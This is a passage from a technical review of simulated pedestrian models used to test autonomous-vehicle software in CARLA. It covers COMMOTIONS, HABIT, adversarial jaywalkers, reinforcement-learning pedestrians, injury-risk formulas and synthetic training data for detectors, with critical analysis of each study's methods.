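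The simulated pedestrian receives a noisy measurement of the car's position. In one version, the error is in the angle between the car and the horizon, a cue people use to judge distance. From an eye height of 1.6 metres, an error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) changes the estimated distance by 0.6 metres for a car 10 metres away and by 8 metres for one 40 metres away. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, then estimates the car's position and speed. The pedestrian acts on a random draw from the plausible estimates rather than the best one.

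Next, the program compares the pedestrian's options, which are to keep the present speed or to change it by various amounts. For each option, it imagines crossing before the car and crossing after it, and adds up the rewards over each imagined future, with later rewards counting for less. The reward at any moment is

k₁v − k₂v² − k₃a²

where v is speed and a is acceleration. The first term rewards progress, and the other two stand for effort and discomfort. At constant speed, the reward is highest when v = k₁/(2k₂), so a k₁ that is 2.8 times k₂ gives a preferred walking speed of 1.4 metres per second.

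The value of each option to the pedestrian also depends on what the driver will do. The program estimates how good yielding and not yielding would be for the driver, given the pedestrian's action, and converts these values into probabilities. If yielding scores one point higher than not yielding, the program calculates a 73% probability that the driver will yield. This allows a simulated road user to influence the other by how it moves. For example, a driver can brake early to encourage a pedestrian to cross.

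Because the estimates fluctuate, the program keeps a running average of each option's value and changes the pedestrian's speed only when one option beats "no change" by a set margin. The new speed then takes effect gradually.

Under these assumptions, the pedestrian hesitates at the kerb even though the model has no rule for hesitation. Suppose the car seems to be 4 seconds away but could equally well be 3 or 5. An extra second would help the pedestrian very little, but one second less could mean a collision, so the uncertainty makes crossing less attractive and the pedestrian slows down.

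Markkula and colleagues tested which versions of the model could reproduce five habits of real road users. Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is yielding, hesitate in front of one that isn't, and start to cross before a yielding car has fully stopped. Drivers speed up to claim priority, or brake harder than necessary to show they are giving way. A simple version that looked only half a second ahead reproduced two of these. Only a version with noisy perception, long-term rewards and reasoning about the other person reproduced all five.

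They then compared the model's predictions with the results of two simulator experiments at Leeds. In the first, 60 people completed 7,200 trials in a CAVE, with cars that either kept their speed or braked. When the car braked, people tended to cross either early or once it had almost stopped, and the model predicted both peaks. In the second, 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians met in pairs in linked simulators, 1,280 times in all. The model predicted well how the initial gap and the presence of a zebra crossing affected how often the pedestrian went first.

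The researchers did not fit the model's settings to either dataset, which makes the agreement more convincing. But they used the first experiment to choose between versions of the model, and they excluded settings that made a road user stand still indefinitely. Both experiments also used simulated traffic, so a model that matches their results may differ from behaviour on the street in the same ways that behaviour in virtual reality does.

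### The same zebra crossing with two pedestrian models

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) put the COMMOTIONS pedestrian model into CARLA and compared it with the standard walker. Markkula, a co-author, supplied the model, according to Wang's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

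The experiments tested each pedestrian with two kinds of driving software. CARLA's built-in controller follows the lane and makes an emergency stop when something comes within a set distance. Autoware, which is open source, detects the pedestrian with the car's sensors and plans a response.

In every run, the car approached a zebra crossing on a straight, otherwise empty road at 30 km/h. The pedestrian appeared 2 metres from the kerb, standing still, when the car's time-to-arrival (TTA) was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds, which put the car 50 to 150 metres away. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations of two pedestrians, two controllers and four TTAs 20 times. With COMMOTIONS, the 20 runs used five simulated individuals with different settings, four times each.

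| Outcome | CARLA's walker | COMMOTIONS pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Several, mostly at TTAs of 10 to 14 s | None |
| Pedestrian crossed before the car | No clear trend with TTA | About 10% at 6 s, rising to nearly 100% at 18 s |
| Braking harder than 2.5 m/s², CARLA's controller | Over 80% of runs at 6 s | Under 20% at every TTA |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) under 1.5 s | Several runs at 14 s | Almost none |

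Autoware rarely braked hard for the COMMOTIONS pedestrian. With CARLA's controller, the standard pedestrian often crossed first even when the car was only 6 seconds away.

The collisions at 10 to 14 seconds are odd, because a walker that set off at once would have needed only about 4 seconds to reach the far side of the lane. The walkers must have started late or had further to go. CARLA places its walkers at the nearest suitable point on its navigation map, so some started in a slightly different position. They may also have been waiting for a traffic light, since CARLA's code makes walkers obey the nearest light even if it doesn't control the crossing. A walker that sets off when such a light changes will sometimes step out just as a car arrives. If this is the cause, the collision rate depends on the timing of the lights and could be quite different at another crossing.

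The COMMOTIONS pedestrian shows a realistic trend in the gaps it accepts, but it may accept too few of them. A pedestrian who appears when the car is 6 seconds away needs about 2 seconds to start walking and reach the kerb, which leaves a gap of about 4 seconds. The COMMOTIONS pedestrian went first in only about 10% of these runs, whereas people in the experiment by Cavallo and colleagues accepted half of the 3.7-second gaps. The comparison is rough because Cavallo's participants could watch the traffic beforehand and time their start. At the longer TTAs, anyone who sets off promptly has several seconds to spare, so only the 6-second runs test a difficult decision.

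The absence of collisions reflects the pedestrian's caution as well as the car's driving, and it is weak evidence of safety. Zero collisions in 80 COMMOTIONS runs with one controller would be compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 4% even if the runs were independent, and repeated runs of the same simulated individual are not fully independent. The experiment does show that the choice of pedestrian model can determine whether the same driving software seems to pass or fail.

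### Tuning a car's brakes on risky encounters

Wang and colleagues also looked for dangerous encounters that a realistic pedestrian might cause. They created 100 COMMOTIONS individuals and searched for the TTA between 6 and 18 seconds that gave each one the lowest PET with CARLA's controller. They ran up to 60 trials per individual, using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new value to try from the results so far.

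Only eight of the 100 individuals ever had a PET below 1.5 seconds, the researchers' limit for a safe encounter. Most of these encounters happened at TTAs of 6 to 10 seconds. Even the riskiest individuals crossed safely in some repetitions.

The researchers then tuned one setting of CARLA's controller, the distance at which it starts an emergency stop, between 4 and 25 metres. They did this separately with three sets of encounters:

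- the eight risky COMMOTIONS encounters
- the same number of COMMOTIONS individuals with random TTAs
- the same number of encounters with an exaggerated jaywalker, also with random TTAs.

The jaywalker model comes from *Adversarial jaywalker modeling for simulation-based testing of Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Muktadir and Whitehead, 2022). It is a state machine with six states, including waiting, crossing and frozen. The simulated pedestrian can dash into the road, stop in the middle or run back.

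The tuning program rejected a braking distance if any encounter in the set had a PET below 1.5 seconds or needed braking harder than 2.5 m/s². Among the remaining distances, it looked for the one that delayed the car least compared with an empty road. The researchers scored each tuned controller on the 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, each at the TTA that had been most dangerous before tuning.

| Encounters used for tuning | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
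|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky COMMOTIONS | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The default controller braked suddenly in 83% of these runs, up from under 20% in the first experiment, because the scoring used each individual's worst case.

The car tuned on the jaywalker started braking much earlier. It kept every post-encroachment time (PET) above 1.5 seconds, but it braked suddenly more than twice as often as the car tuned on risky COMMOTIONS encounters and lost five times as much time. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning on exaggerated pedestrians makes a car overcautious, and that using realistic ones can make it both safer and smoother.

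The time lost is small in every case. Braking from 30 km/h to a stop and accelerating back to that speed, both at 2.5 m/s², takes 3.3 seconds longer than driving through at constant speed, so an average loss of 0.25 seconds equals one full stop in 13 encounters. The difference in sudden braking would matter more to passengers.

The scoring also favours the COMMOTIONS-tuned cars, since all 100 test encounters use the COMMOTIONS pedestrian. A car tuned on the jaywalker had to cope with dashes and retreats that never occurred in the test. Scoring all the cars on jaywalkers might have reversed the order.

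The lowest PET of 1.80 seconds is partly a result of the experiment's design. The 100 encounters used for scoring include the eight risky ones used for tuning, which were the only ones below 1.5 seconds before tuning. The tuning rejected any braking distance that left one of these eight below that limit, so good results on them were to be expected. A fairer test would score the car on risky individuals not used in tuning. On the other measures, the car tuned on random encounters did slightly better than the one tuned on risky encounters, so only the lowest PET supports selecting risky encounters for tuning.

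Wang and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, with one pedestrian, one car and one tuned setting. CARLA's controller doesn't actively yield, so the experiment could not test whether a car learns to slow down and let a waiting pedestrian go first. It also used no real vehicle or live pedestrian. One could find out whether realistic pedestrians produce better driving by tuning one car on each pedestrian model, then testing both cars with people in virtual reality or with a third pedestrian model not used in tuning either car.

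### The case for adversarial pedestrians

The jaywalker is an adversarial pedestrian, designed to make driving software fail. Other researchers train a pedestrian to collide with the car. *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* argues that algorithms built for realistic behaviour have difficulty exposing a car's weaknesses in extreme and unlikely situations.

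The COMMOTIONS search supports this argument. After thousands of simulated encounters, the closest of the 100 worst cases still had a post-encroachment time (PET) of 1.05 seconds, a near miss. A search using a simulated pedestrian that aims for the car should find failures much faster.

COMMOTIONS models a pedestrian who always pays attention to the car and weighs the consequences, so it leaves out people who don't, such as somebody who is drunk or a child chasing a ball. Real people can also dash, stop and retreat as the jaywalker does. Children in Sprenger's pilot study made false starts and waited on the road. The jaywalker is unrealistic because it does these things too often, and that matters more for tuning a car than for finding its faults.

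As with CARLA's own walkers, a collision reveals a fault only if the car could have avoided it. At 30 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 8.5 metres to stop. If it hits an adversarial pedestrian who stepped out 20 metres ahead, the software is at fault, however strangely the pedestrian behaved.

Developers can use adversarial pedestrians to find faults, but not to estimate how often those faults would occur on a street. To tune everyday behavior, such as when the car brakes, they also need simulated pedestrians who behave in typical ways, each about as often as real pedestrians do.

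*Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) describes a method in which a single number controls how aggressively a nearby car behaves. A similar control for pedestrians could let experimenters raise the difficulty gradually and find the level at which the driving software begins to fail.

### Pedestrians that learn to cross

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* describes a second replacement for CARLA's walker, a pedestrian trained to cross by reinforcement learning. Every 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 metres per second, run at 3 or step back at 2. It perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away, and its perception of their distance contains errors. Each change of movement begins after an average delay of 0.35 seconds.

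The pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the other side and up to 5 for progress on the way. It loses 120 points for a collision, 3 for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle, and 0.02 for every tenth of a second. It also loses a small amount for running or stepping back.

During training, the researchers kept CARLA's cars from yielding to pedestrians, so that the pedestrian couldn't rely on them to stop. They then compared the trained pedestrian with CARLA's standard walker in the same traffic.

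| Result | Learned pedestrian | CARLA's walker |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings attempted | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Collisions | 7.5% | 23.3% |

The learned pedestrian got across in 82.3% of attempts and was still waiting after a minute in 10.2%. On a map it had not seen before, its collision rate was 9.5%, which fell to 8.2% after further training on that map.

The model reproduced ten patterns reported in studies of real pedestrians. For example, it accepted a previously refused gap after waiting for a while, stepped back when a car came too close, and crossed lane by lane more often in dense traffic. For most patterns, the researchers checked the direction of the effect but not its size.

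A collision rate of 7.5% is far too high for a real street, and the scoring partly explains it. A successful crossing earns about 45 points and a collision loses 120. Near the end of the minute, the pedestrian therefore scores better on average by crossing than by waiting if the collision risk is below about 27% (45 divided by 165, ignoring the smaller penalties), which is a risk no sensible person would accept. A larger penalty for collisions should make the pedestrian more careful, but it might also leave it waiting at the kerb more often.

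This group's pedestrian avoided CARLA's cars better than the standard walker did. Unlike Wang, Dogar and colleagues, the group did not tune or test any driving software with it, so the results do not show whether a car trained with it would drive better.

In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, the Leeds researchers Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together, so that each learned to respond to the other. Both had imprecise vision, and the pedestrian chose where to look and saw the car less precisely when looking away from it. The pedestrian could change speed only from one step to the next, and doing so took effort. The driver's acceleration changed gradually. The researchers compared the simulated pedestrian with recordings from a real street.

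The recordings came from a zebra crossing in Leeds. The researchers kept only encounters between one pedestrian and one vehicle that lasted at least 6 seconds and were undisturbed by anyone else. This left 34 encounters from 311 pedestrians and 49,167 vehicles travelling in the chosen directions.

The researchers compared four versions of the model with a network that simply imitated the recorded movements. The mismatch score in the table measures how unusual the simulated speeds, distances and other features would be in the real data. The average displacement error (ADE) covers the whole path, while the final displacement error covers only its end. Lower is better for all three.

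| Model | Mismatch score | ADE | Final displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 3.92 | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |
| No human limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Limited vision only | 3.28 | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Limited movement only | 3.19 | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Both limits | 2.42 | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |

Without limits on movement, the simulated pedestrians hurried across and always went first. With both limits, they slowed down before crossing, as the people in the recordings did. They also learned to look towards approaching cars, although the researchers gave them no rule or reward for this.

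The comparison is weak evidence about imitation networks in general, because 34 encounters are very few to learn from. For the main results, the researchers also scored the models on the same encounters they used to fit them. When they repeated the analysis with a third of the data held back each time, the models ranked in the same order, so the advantage of the human limits doesn't seem to come from overfitting.

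Even with the best version, the simulated pedestrian usually went first in encounters where the real driver had gone first. Driving software trained with this pedestrian would get too little practice with people who wait for the car to pass.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (2026) proposes training simulated pedestrians together with the self-driving car. The two could develop habits around each other that real people don't have. For example, if the pedestrians learn that this car always brakes, they may start to step out in front of it at distances no real person would accept. Fitting the pedestrians to street recordings, as the Leeds group did, would help limit such habits.

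## Experiments that put recorded human motion into CARLA

In HABIT, a CARLA benchmark by Ramesh and colleagues, pedestrians replay recorded human movements but don't judge whether there is time to cross. Models such as COMMOTIONS instead change when and how fast a simulated pedestrian crosses, but not how the body moves. Three driving systems that had few or no collisions on CARLA's standard test collided once every 135 to 190 metres on HABIT.

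### From a recording to a path on the street

HABIT starts from about 30,000 recordings of everyday activities, mostly from AMASS, an archive of motion-capture data. Each recording has a short text description. A program searched the descriptions for words related to walking and movement, which left 5,108 recordings. The researchers then reviewed these and removed those that didn't suit traffic, which left 4,730.

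The keyword search, which did most of the selecting, matches actions rather than situations, so a recording of someone walking across a laboratory passes as easily as one of someone walking across a street.

Each recording describes the pose of SMPL, a standard digital body, 20 times per second. It also gives the direction the body faces and how far the hips have moved since the previous frame, measured from the body's own point of view. To get a path on the street, the program rotates each of these small movements into street directions and adds them up:

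T_t = T_0 + R_1v_1 + R_2v_2 + … + R_tv_t

T_t is the position in frame t, T_0 is the starting position, v is the movement in one frame relative to the direction the body faces, and R is the rotation that converts v to street directions. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 7 centimetres forwards in each frame. If they face north for 20 frames and east for the next 20, they end up 1.4 metres north and 1.4 metres east of the start.

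Errors also add up, but they stay small over a single crossing. A pedestrian whose heading is off by 2 degrees throughout a 7-metre crossing ends up 24 centimetres to one side.

This method's advantage is that the path and leg movements come from the same recording. The pedestrian speeds up and slows down as the recorded person did, whereas CARLA's standard walker reaches full speed within one simulation step.

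### Fitting the movement to CARLA's skeleton

Converting recorded motion to the skeleton of a simulated character is called retargeting. CARLA lets users control the bones of its pedestrians, which several other simulators don't, but its skeleton differs from SMPL's. Ramesh and colleagues convert each frame as follows:

1. They turn each joint's rotation into a matrix, so that rotations can be combined by multiplication.
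2. They change the coordinate axes, because SMPL and CARLA's game engine use opposite conventions (right-handed and left-handed).
3. They match each SMPL joint to the closest one in CARLA. CARLA has fewer joints in the spine, so they combine the rotations of two SMPL joints into one.
4. They express the rotations relative to a new reference pose with the arms stretched out, because CARLA's own neutral pose is slightly bent.
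5. They convert each rotation into three angles, the form that CARLA accepts.

In extreme poses, the three angles can distort the figure's skin around a joint. The researchers argue that the skeleton's pose is still correct because the conversion follows fixed mathematical steps, but they did not measure the remaining error in the joint positions.

Copying joint angles from a recorded person to a CARLA figure can make the figure's feet slide on the ground. If the figure's legs are 5% shorter than the person's, its steps are 5% shorter too. Unless the program shortens the figure's path to match, which the paper doesn't describe, the feet slide about 7 centimetres in every 1.4-metre stride.

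The researchers checked the figures' appearance by running a pose detector on 12,000 HABIT frames. The detector, trained only on real photographs, had an AP50 of 93.4% and placed 95.7% of the joints within a loose tolerance and 69.2% within a stricter one, close to its usual performance on photographs. This shows that the bodies look human in single frames, but the test doesn't measure whether they move realistically from one frame to the next. The researchers didn't run the same check on CARLA's standard animation.

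### When HABIT's pedestrians set off

HABIT sorts its recordings into "crossing", "attempting to cross" and "not crossing" by how far the body moves forwards, not by what the recorded person intended. Someone who took two steps towards a table in a laboratory could become a pedestrian who starts to cross and then changes their mind.

The benchmark places pedestrians at random points on the pavement near the ego vehicle's route. They stand there, gesturing or shifting their posture, until the ego vehicle comes close enough from the right direction or another trigger in the scenario fires. The program then blends the standing pose into the first pose of a recorded movement and plays the recording.

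The start of a crossing may therefore be less realistic than the rest. A recording that begins with a person standing still includes the real weight shift and first step, but if it begins in mid-stride, the program has to generate them. A pedestrian's posture could give the driver the most warning during this transition.

The program reroutes pedestrians around walls and parked cars but lets them collide with moving cars. Nothing in the described procedure makes a pedestrian wait for a car to pass, hurry because one is close, or turn back. As in other scripted crossings, the pedestrian starts crossing because a car is near, though for a real person that is often a reason to stay on the kerb.

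### Generating movements instead of replaying them

A recording can only show what somebody did in front of the equipment, but text-to-motion models can generate a movement from a written description, such as a drunk person stumbling into the road. In *Walk-the-Talk*, Ramesh and Flohr (2024) present such a model for traffic scenes and retarget its output to CARLA. The model takes just under 3 seconds on average to generate a movement, which is fast enough for preparing scenes in advance. But a car at 50 km/h covers about 40 metres in that time, so the model couldn't generate a pedestrian's response to the car during a live encounter.

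Another method simulates a body with weight and joint forces, and trains a controller to keep it upright. Ramesh and colleagues describe one such system, PACER+, which follows a given path while imitating recorded styles and gestures. A body that can fall over has to shift its weight before it lifts a foot, so the controller has to learn some of the preparatory movement that CARLA's walkers lack. Ramesh and colleagues say that PACER+ has not yet scaled to large interactive simulations.

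HABIT's tools can also extract movements from video by locating the joints in each frame and estimating a three-dimensional pose. Street videos could supply people who were really about to cross, which the motion-capture archive does not. For now, the video extraction is mainly a demonstration. Recovering an accurate path from a moving camera remains difficult, and the benchmark does not include the 75 short clips of bystanders that the researchers selected from one video dataset.

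### How the driving systems performed

The benchmark has 110 routes and 12 kinds of weather. Each scenario contains 30 vehicles, 20 pedestrians with varied behaviour and 10 more in the background. The researchers tested three end-to-end systems:

- InterFuser, which combines perception, prediction and planning in one network
- TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar data
- BEVDriver, which plans with a large language model and an internal view of the scene from above.

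They also ran InterFuser on two variants of the benchmark, one where all pedestrians stayed idle and one where all of them tried to cross from left to right.

| Test | Collisions per km | Estimated risk of serious injury | Needless braking | ADE of pedestrian forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, full benchmark | 5.24 | 11.0% | 33% | 1.64 |
| TransFuser, full benchmark | 7.43 | 12.9% | 12% | 1.87 |
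| BEVDriver, full benchmark | 7.19 | 12.4% | – | – |
| InterFuser, idle pedestrians | 0.16 | 8.4% | 64% | 1.84 |
| InterFuser, pedestrians from the left | 8.35 | 12.2% | 9% | 2.19 |

On CARLA's public Leaderboard, InterFuser had zero collisions per kilometre. BEVDriver doesn't forecast pedestrians' paths, so the last two measures don't apply to it.

In the idle test, InterFuser often braked unnecessarily for people who were standing still, and in one example it waited 12 seconds before driving on. Its average displacement error (ADE) was 1.84, presumably in metres. Predicting that everyone would stay still would have given an error close to zero, so InterFuser must have expected many of the bystanders to walk.

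Ramesh and colleagues define needless braking as the share of braking events that happen when no pedestrian is crossing. In a test where nobody crosses, that share should be 100%, but they report 64%. They must have counted some of the braking as justified, perhaps for red lights or other vehicles, but the paper doesn't list these exceptions.

The measure can also penalise sensible driving. If a person steps forward and then stops, braking for them counts as needless because they didn't cross, although a careful human driver would probably brake too.

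### Pedestrians from the left

When all pedestrians came from the left, InterFuser hit more of them and hardly ever braked in advance. In the researchers' example, a pedestrian walks to the right while InterFuser predicts movement to the left. They attribute this to unbalanced training data, in which most pedestrians presumably crossed from the right.

This explanation is plausible, and the larger forecasting error supports it. But no matching test had pedestrians coming only from the right, and the timing of the trigger could also cause a difference between the two directions.

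Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h on the right-hand side of a two-lane road, and a pedestrian sets off when it is 25 metres away. The car arrives in 3 seconds. A pedestrian from the right steps straight into the car's lane and has left it after 2.5 seconds. A pedestrian from the left first spends 2.5 seconds in the other lane and is in front of the car when it arrives. With this trigger distance, even a car that makes no predictions would hit only the pedestrian from the left. (With a shorter distance, it would be the other way round.)

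A test with pedestrians only from the right, using several trigger distances, would show how much of the difference comes from InterFuser's predictions.

### The injury formula

Counting collisions treats a bump at walking pace like an impact at 50 km/h, so HABIT also estimates the risk of a serious injury. It uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). The formula gives the probability that a pedestrian's worst injury is at level 3 or higher, which includes a broken thigh bone:

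P = 1 / (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288v))

Here v is the impact speed in metres per second. At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), the exponent is −0.036 and P is 51%. At zero speed, P is 4%, because a curve of this type never reaches zero.

Impact speeds calculated from the risks in the results are typically only about 13 to 16 km/h on the full benchmark. The cars may have been braking when they hit somebody, or pedestrians may have walked into slow-moving cars. The results don't distinguish a car driving into a pedestrian from a pedestrian walking into the side of a car.

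Ramesh and colleagues take the formula from a US government report by Yanagisawa, Swanson and colleagues (2017), *Estimation of Potential Safety Benefits for Pedestrian Crash Avoidance/Mitigation Systems*. That report's section on injury risk has a different formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(0.57 × (8.71 − i)))

In this version, i is the number of a speed band, and each band is 5 mph wide. At 40 km/h, just under 25 mph, i is 5, so P is 11% instead of 51%.

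A mix-up of units doesn't explain the difference. In the original formula, the risk reaches 50% at about 66 km/h. In HABIT's version, it reaches 50% at v = 11, which is 40 km/h if v is in metres per second, 18 km/h if in miles per hour, and about 84 km/h if v is the number of a speed band.

The original figures are uncertain. Yanagisawa and colleagues used police-reported crashes from 2011 and 2012, and the car's speed was unknown in about 80% of them. In a later conference paper with nearly the same title, Yanagisawa, Azeredo and colleagues add that the databases record the speed before the conflict, not at impact. They included only crashes in which the driver did not try to avoid the pedestrian, so the two speeds should usually be similar.

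The AAA Foundation, a US road-safety organisation, used crashes investigated between 1994 and 1998 to estimate the risk of severe injury. Its definition of a severe injury may differ from the one used in the other two columns.

| Impact speed | HABIT's formula | Yanagisawa and colleagues | AAA Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 mph (26 km/h) | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| 23 mph (37 km/h) | 45% | 11% | 25% |
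| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 70% | 27% | 50% |

HABIT's formula gives the highest risk at all three speeds. In the government report, about 4% of cases at 5 to 10 mph involved serious injuries. That range includes HABIT's typical impact speeds, and the figure is roughly a third of the risks HABIT reports. The comparison between driving systems is more reliable than the percentages, because all of these estimates give a higher risk for a faster impact.

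A future version of the benchmark could use newer data. The IIHS, a US insurance industry institute, has calculated injury risks by impact speed from 202 more recent crashes and examined the effect of the height of the car's front end.

### What caused the extra collisions

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that systems trained on rule-based pedestrians can't cope with the variety of real human movement. These systems do perform badly on HABIT, but the rise in collisions has several possible causes besides realistic motion.

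The number of pedestrians directly affects the number of collisions per kilometre, even if the car drives equally well. A car that hits one in four of the people who step out in front of it has 0.25 collisions per kilometre if one person steps out per kilometre, and 5 if 20 do. HABIT and the Leaderboard use different routes and different numbers of pedestrians, so their collision rates per kilometre aren't directly comparable. Collisions per crossing would be a fairer measure.

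Depending on the trigger distance, some pedestrians may also step out too close to the car for braking to prevent a collision. Ramesh and colleagues don't report that distance or how many of the collisions were avoidable.

The variant with idle pedestrians is the closest thing to a control. In it, InterFuser encountered human-looking bodies with recorded gestures and postures, but its collision rate was about 97% lower than on the full benchmark. Unfamiliar bodies beside the road therefore cause few collisions on their own, and nearly all of the increase depends on whether and when people move towards or into the road.

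Motion may still have contributed to the collisions. Real people walk along curved paths, change speed and lean, and software trained on stiff figures walking in straight lines may detect them late or predict their paths badly. Recording whether the software had detected each pedestrian before a collision, and what path it had predicted for them, would show how often this happened.

HABIT's mix of movements isn't representative of a street either. The recordings include falls as well as ordinary walking, and the researchers aimed for a balanced range of behaviours, whereas most real crossings are uneventful. HABIT's pedestrians, like adversarial ones, are therefore useful for finding faults in these systems but not for estimating how often the systems would hit people in a city.

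### Why HABIT and COMMOTIONS point in opposite directions

Cars hit HABIT's recorded-motion pedestrians more often than they hit the pedestrians in CARLA's standard test. But in experiments that used both the COMMOTIONS pedestrian and CARLA's standard walker, cars hit the standard walker several times and never hit the COMMOTIONS pedestrian. It seems odd that collisions rise with one replacement and fall with the other if both are more realistic.

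A COMMOTIONS pedestrian estimates when the car will arrive and usually waits if there isn't enough time to cross, so it avoids many dangerous encounters without the car having to react. HABIT's pedestrians have more realistic bodies, but the car's approach triggers their movement. Even with a natural gait, a person who walks out in front of a car without considering its speed is likely to be hit.

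The two experiments also used different baselines. HABIT compares its results with those from the Leaderboard, where pedestrians follow scripts. InterFuser had completed the Leaderboard without a collision, so its result could only get worse. Wang, Dogar and colleagues compared COMMOTIONS with a free walker that follows CARLA's crossing rules and sometimes steps out at a bad moment, which left room for improvement.

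The COMMOTIONS experiment had a single car on an empty road, whereas HABIT used full routes with other traffic. Neither experiment tested the other's driving software.

### An experiment that would separate motion from decisions

To find out how much each change matters, researchers would have to vary the changes independently while keeping the routes, number of pedestrians and driving software the same. The table shows the six combinations and which ones existing experiments cover.

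| When the pedestrian sets off | Looped walk cycle | Recorded human motion |
|---|---|---|
| When the car comes within a set distance | Scripted pedestrians in standard tests | HABIT |
| Under CARLA's 6-metre rule | CARLA's standard walker | Not tested |
| When the COMMOTIONS model decides to go | Wang, Dogar and colleagues | Not tested |

Comparing columns within a row would show the effect of body movement, and comparing rows within a column would show the effect of the decision to cross. The bottom right-hand combination is the most realistic and would also show whether the two changes interact. For example, natural movement might help a car only if the pedestrian's posture is linked to a decision.

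It is difficult to change how the pedestrian's body moves without also changing its path. A recorded walk has its own speed, so swapping the animation would also change how long the pedestrian spends in the road. The crossing model should set the position and speed in both columns, and the program could then choose recorded steps that fit. A physics-based controller like PACER+ might do this well because it follows a given path, but it couldn't reproduce a standard walker's jump to full speed, so both columns would need the same gradual start.

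When a pedestrian decides to cross, the recorded weight shift should also start about half a second before the pedestrian moves forwards. The figure with the looped walk cycle should wait just as long before moving, so that the car has the same time to react and only the visible warning differs.

For each crossing, the researchers would record the car's distance and speed when the pedestrian stepped out, whether the car could still have stopped, and whether a collision followed. They would also record the post-encroachment time (PET) and any hard braking. The collision rate in encounters where the car could have stopped would measure the driving software, and the share of encounters where it could not have stopped would measure the pedestrian's decisions.

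The experiment would need about 430 independent crossings for each combination to reliably detect a rise in the collision rate from 5% to 10% of crossings. HABIT's 110 routes, with 20 active pedestrians each, could supply up to 2,200 crossings, though some of these pedestrians never cross and the car may not reach them all.

At least one of the driving systems should use body pose to predict crossings, because a system that receives only each pedestrian's position and speed would behave identically in both columns, even if posture revealed what the pedestrians were going to do.

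## Tests of pedestrian detectors trained on synthetic images

Schoovaerts and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector entirely on synthetic data in which every pedestrian had the same body. Its average precision at 50% overlap (AP50), which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.888 on synthetic test images and 0.059 on recordings of real traffic. The detector missed about 90% of the pedestrians in the real recordings.

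The detector uses an event camera, in which each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes by more than a set amount. A walking person therefore appears as a moving outline, while someone standing still disappears. To imitate such a camera, the researchers rendered 19 scripted scenes in Unreal Engine at 300 frames per second and compared each frame with the one before. The resulting dataset, UnrealEvent, has 50,692 labelled images.

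They then continued training the detector on 2,436 images from the real recordings, a step known as fine-tuning.

| Training data | Test data | Pedestrian AP50 | Vehicle AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.888 | 0.991 |
| Synthetic | Real | 0.059 | 0.074 |
| Synthetic, then 2,436 real images | Real | 0.356 | 0.606 |

Fine-tuning on the 2,436 real images raised the pedestrian score sixfold, but training on the 50,000 synthetic images first brought no measurable benefit. A detector trained from scratch on the same real images had an AP50 of 0.501, averaged over pedestrians and vehicles. The fine-tuned detector in the table averaged 0.481, and a version in which fine-tuning could change the whole network, not only its final part, averaged 0.496.

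Schoovaerts and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference between pedestrians and vehicles to their use of one pedestrian body model but six vehicle models. But before fine-tuning, the vehicle score fell as steeply as the pedestrian score, so most of the loss probably had another cause, such as the simulated sensor. Real pedestrians are also harder to detect than vehicles in these recordings. An earlier detector trained only on real data scored 0.134 for pedestrians and 0.314 for vehicles. Pedestrians cover fewer pixels, and at walking pace they trigger fewer events. More varied bodies may help, but the researchers did not test this.

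### The standard design

In most studies of synthetic training data, researchers train a detector on synthetic images, test it on real ones, and compare it with the same detector trained on real images. A test on synthetic images shows whether the detector learned its task at all.

Researchers who train a detector on a mix of real and synthetic images also need to compare it with one trained on the real images alone. Without that comparison, UnrealEvent would have looked like a success for synthetic data.

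### Lidar: cars transfer better than people

In *RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the network had to label every point in a lidar scan as belonging to a car, a person, the road and so on. The score for each class is the number of points correctly labelled as that class, divided by the number of points that belong to the class or that the network assigned to it. The table gives the scores on real scans, in per cent.

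| Training data | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 95.7 | 63.4 |
| RealDriveSim (synthetic) | 82.8 | 20.3 |
| SynLiDAR (an older synthetic dataset) | 42.0 | 12.4 |

Training on the newer synthetic dataset nearly doubled the score for cars, bringing it within 13 points of the score from training on real scans. For people, the gap was still 43 points. The network labels each scan separately, so it cannot compare a pedestrian's position in one scan with the next. The gap must therefore come from differences other than movement, such as the shape and posture of the bodies, where they stand, or how the simulated laser samples them.

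A lidar detector can learn something useful even from very crude simulated bodies. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect road users at two real junctions after training only on synthetic scans. The organisers supplied digital twins (virtual copies) of the junctions, but these contained no walking pedestrians.

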